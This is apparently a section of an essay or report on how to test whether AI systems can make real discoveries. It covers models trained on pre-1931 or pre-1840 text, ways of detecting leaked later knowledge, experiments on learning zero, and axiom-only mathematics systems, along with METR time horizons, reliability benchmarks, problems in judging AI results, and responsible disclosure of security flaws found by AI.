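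In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. So far they have reported results for a simpler test of whether models trained on text that predates digital computers can learn to program from a few examples.

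The models solved some problems when they had 100 tries at each, but far fewer than similar models trained on the web. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is reuse (level 1) at most.

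#### Leaks from the future

Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", but their own results show that later knowledge is hard to keep out. An earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, they report. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Later ideas may also have come from the modern Claude models that helped train talkie to hold conversations.

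Researchers have several ways to check whether later information has leaked into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how surprising a description of each event is to the model, and also asks the model what happened. If the model correctly describes an event from after its cutoff, there has probably been a leak.

A jump in surprise at text from after the cutoff doesn't prove that the training data excluded later text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese trained on text up to 1840, found that surprise also rose on post-1840 text in models without that cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text. Asking about famous events isn't enough either, because a model that can't answer questions about the Second World War might still have been trained on a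 misdated physics textbook. The evaluator needs to search the training data for the target idea itself.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. A model might therefore fail to rediscover Turing's idea because its training text was poorly transcribed.

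#### Can a model discover zero?

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) ran a much smaller test that let them control the data more closely. They trained models on 10,000 sums using the digits 1 to 9, then tested them on sums that involved zero as a number. The training sums included answers such as 10 and 20, so the models had seen the symbol 0 but never zero as a number.

Some of the models had first learned English from text with digits and mathematical symbols removed. To check the filtering, Zeng and colleagues confirmed that these models assigned arithmetic a much lower probability than models trained on unfiltered text did. But the filtered text still contained numbers written as words, so the models may have learned something about quantity.

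None of the models generalised to zero, though they did generalise when another digit was left out. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those that had learned English needed about half as many. This is one of the clearest recent cases of models failing to form a concept by themselves. But the largest had only 124 million parameters, about a hundredth of talkie's, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

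#### Discoveries after a recent cutoff

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested for discovery using results that came after recent models' knowledge cutoffs, in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched one of the later results. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

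This measures new answers rather than new techniques, so it is closest to reuse. A report should also include wrong proposals, because they can outnumber discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a model drawing on plausible but unsettled ideas produces γ/(1−γ) discoveries for each false statement, where γ is the average chance that one of its proposals is true. If γ is 10%, the model produces nine false statements for every discovery.

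#### Cheaper substitutes

Training a model from scratch is expensive. The simplest alternative is to prompt an existing model to assume it never learned anything after a certain year, as in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026). But the knowledge is still in the model and could affect the answer. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. This makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise a familiar problem from its structure.

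ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* avoids the problem by using made-up scientific laws. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built an AI system called Albert that uses fictional instruments to investigate worlds where these laws hold. Albert can't remember the laws because they don't hold anywhere else. However, people wrote them, probably using familiar kinds of rule, so Albert needs good experiments to find them but not necessarily a new concept.

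Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are structurally unable to make the leap that produced general relativity. Einstein had little data to generalise from, and he couldn't have deduced his starting assumptions because everything else followed from them. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences from those assumptions. An evaluator could test this by taking a model trained only on early physics and running it once with Einstein's assumptions and once without. Zahavy's claim would be supported if the model succeeded only with the assumptions, and refuted if it also succeeded without them.

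### Starting from the axioms

Barkeshli and colleagues describe a more radical proposal called "MathZero", named after AlphaZero, which learned board games from their rules alone. The system would receive only the foundations of mathematics and have to rediscover the rest. It would have no papers to remember, so its developers would not have to worry about leaks in the training text.

The main difficulty is the number of true but pointless statements. Joining ten true statements in pairs with "and" gives about 100 statements, and joining those in pairs gives about 10,000. After five rounds there are roughly 10³², and none of them contains new information. A system therefore needs a way to tell which statements are interesting. AlphaZero could learn from winning and losing, but mathematics has no agreed equivalent.

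Researchers have built small systems of this kind. Minimo starts from the axioms of arithmetic and learns to pose problems it can only just solve. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes an agent that builds a library of useful theorems from axioms and rules of inference. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, Minimo and a similar system, Fermat, have so far worked only on arithmetic and other elementary topics.

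If such a system arrived at the concept of a group without having read about it, the concept would be new to the system, though already known to mathematicians. This would be strong evidence that the system can create frameworks. The evaluator would still have to check that the developers had not built the answer into the system's language or its measure of how interesting an idea is, as happened to some extent with Douglas Lenat's AM.

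### What popular measures miss

The evaluation group METR measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

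These figures measure how much work a model can do, not whether any of it is new. Erdős's 1947 argument takes less than a page, while converting a large program to another programming language can take weeks using only known methods. A long time horizon does help invention indirectly, since a system that can work for days can try more ideas.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (November 2026), measures reliability on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. For comparison, a model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five answers in a row right 86% of the time.

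Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without showing its worst. Best performance is useful to an evaluator looking for invention, because one new technique is enough even if 99 other attempts fail. But someone deciding whether to trust a model with routine work needs to know how often it makes simple mistakes. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so evaluators can't infer one score from the other.

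In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the gap could still be widening if performance on verifiable tasks is rising faster.

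If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, evaluators should be careful about extrapolating from lower to higher levels of the working scale. Most of the evidence for levels 1 to 3 comes from proofs, programs and attacks that somebody can check. Creating a framework is an open-ended task, so rapid progress on theorems doesn't show that systems are getting better at creating frameworks equally fast.

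### Who can judge

Feng and colleagues point out that only a handful of mathematicians may be able to evaluate a given solution. Peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, and papers often exceed 100 pages. Lean can check correctness much faster, but experts still have to judge importance. Some of them are under pressure to exaggerate, because mathematicians get more publicity when they overstate AI's contribution to their work.

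AI judges could help with the volume, but they don't yet agree with one another. Barkeshli and colleagues had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT rate five discovery systems against ten criteria. One model answered that AlphaEvolve can recognise that a result is new, one that it can't, and one that it partly can.

The problem is worse with internal models. OpenAI decided for itself that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, and Anthropic's staff checked their own model's attack on AES. Even if company staff are careful and honest, outsiders can't rerun the test with the literature withheld, count the failures or remove a hint from the harness. As a reasonable compromise, outsiders could choose the problems and keep the answers to themselves, the company could run the model and hand over complete logs, and independent experts could grade the methods. Outsiders would still have to rely on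 the company to provide every log.

#### When a security test finds something real

A security test on real software can uncover a flaw that attackers could use. The evaluator then has a duty to tell the software's developers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing the details. Many security researchers allow about 90 days. It is best to agree on a disclosure plan before the test starts, including who will report any flaw and who may read the AI system's logs, which may contain a working attack.

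A new type of flaw is harder to handle because it can affect many products at once. The researchers who found Spectre told chip makers months before announcing it. If an AI system devised a new kind of attack, disclosing it would require similar coordination, possibly among companies that compete with the system's developer.

The delay also makes it harder to grade the method, because specialists can't compare an unpublished technique with earlier work. The evaluator can let a few outside experts read the details in confidence. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the write-up, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered the text. Once the full write-up appears, readers can recompute the code to confirm that the method existed when the fingerprint was published.
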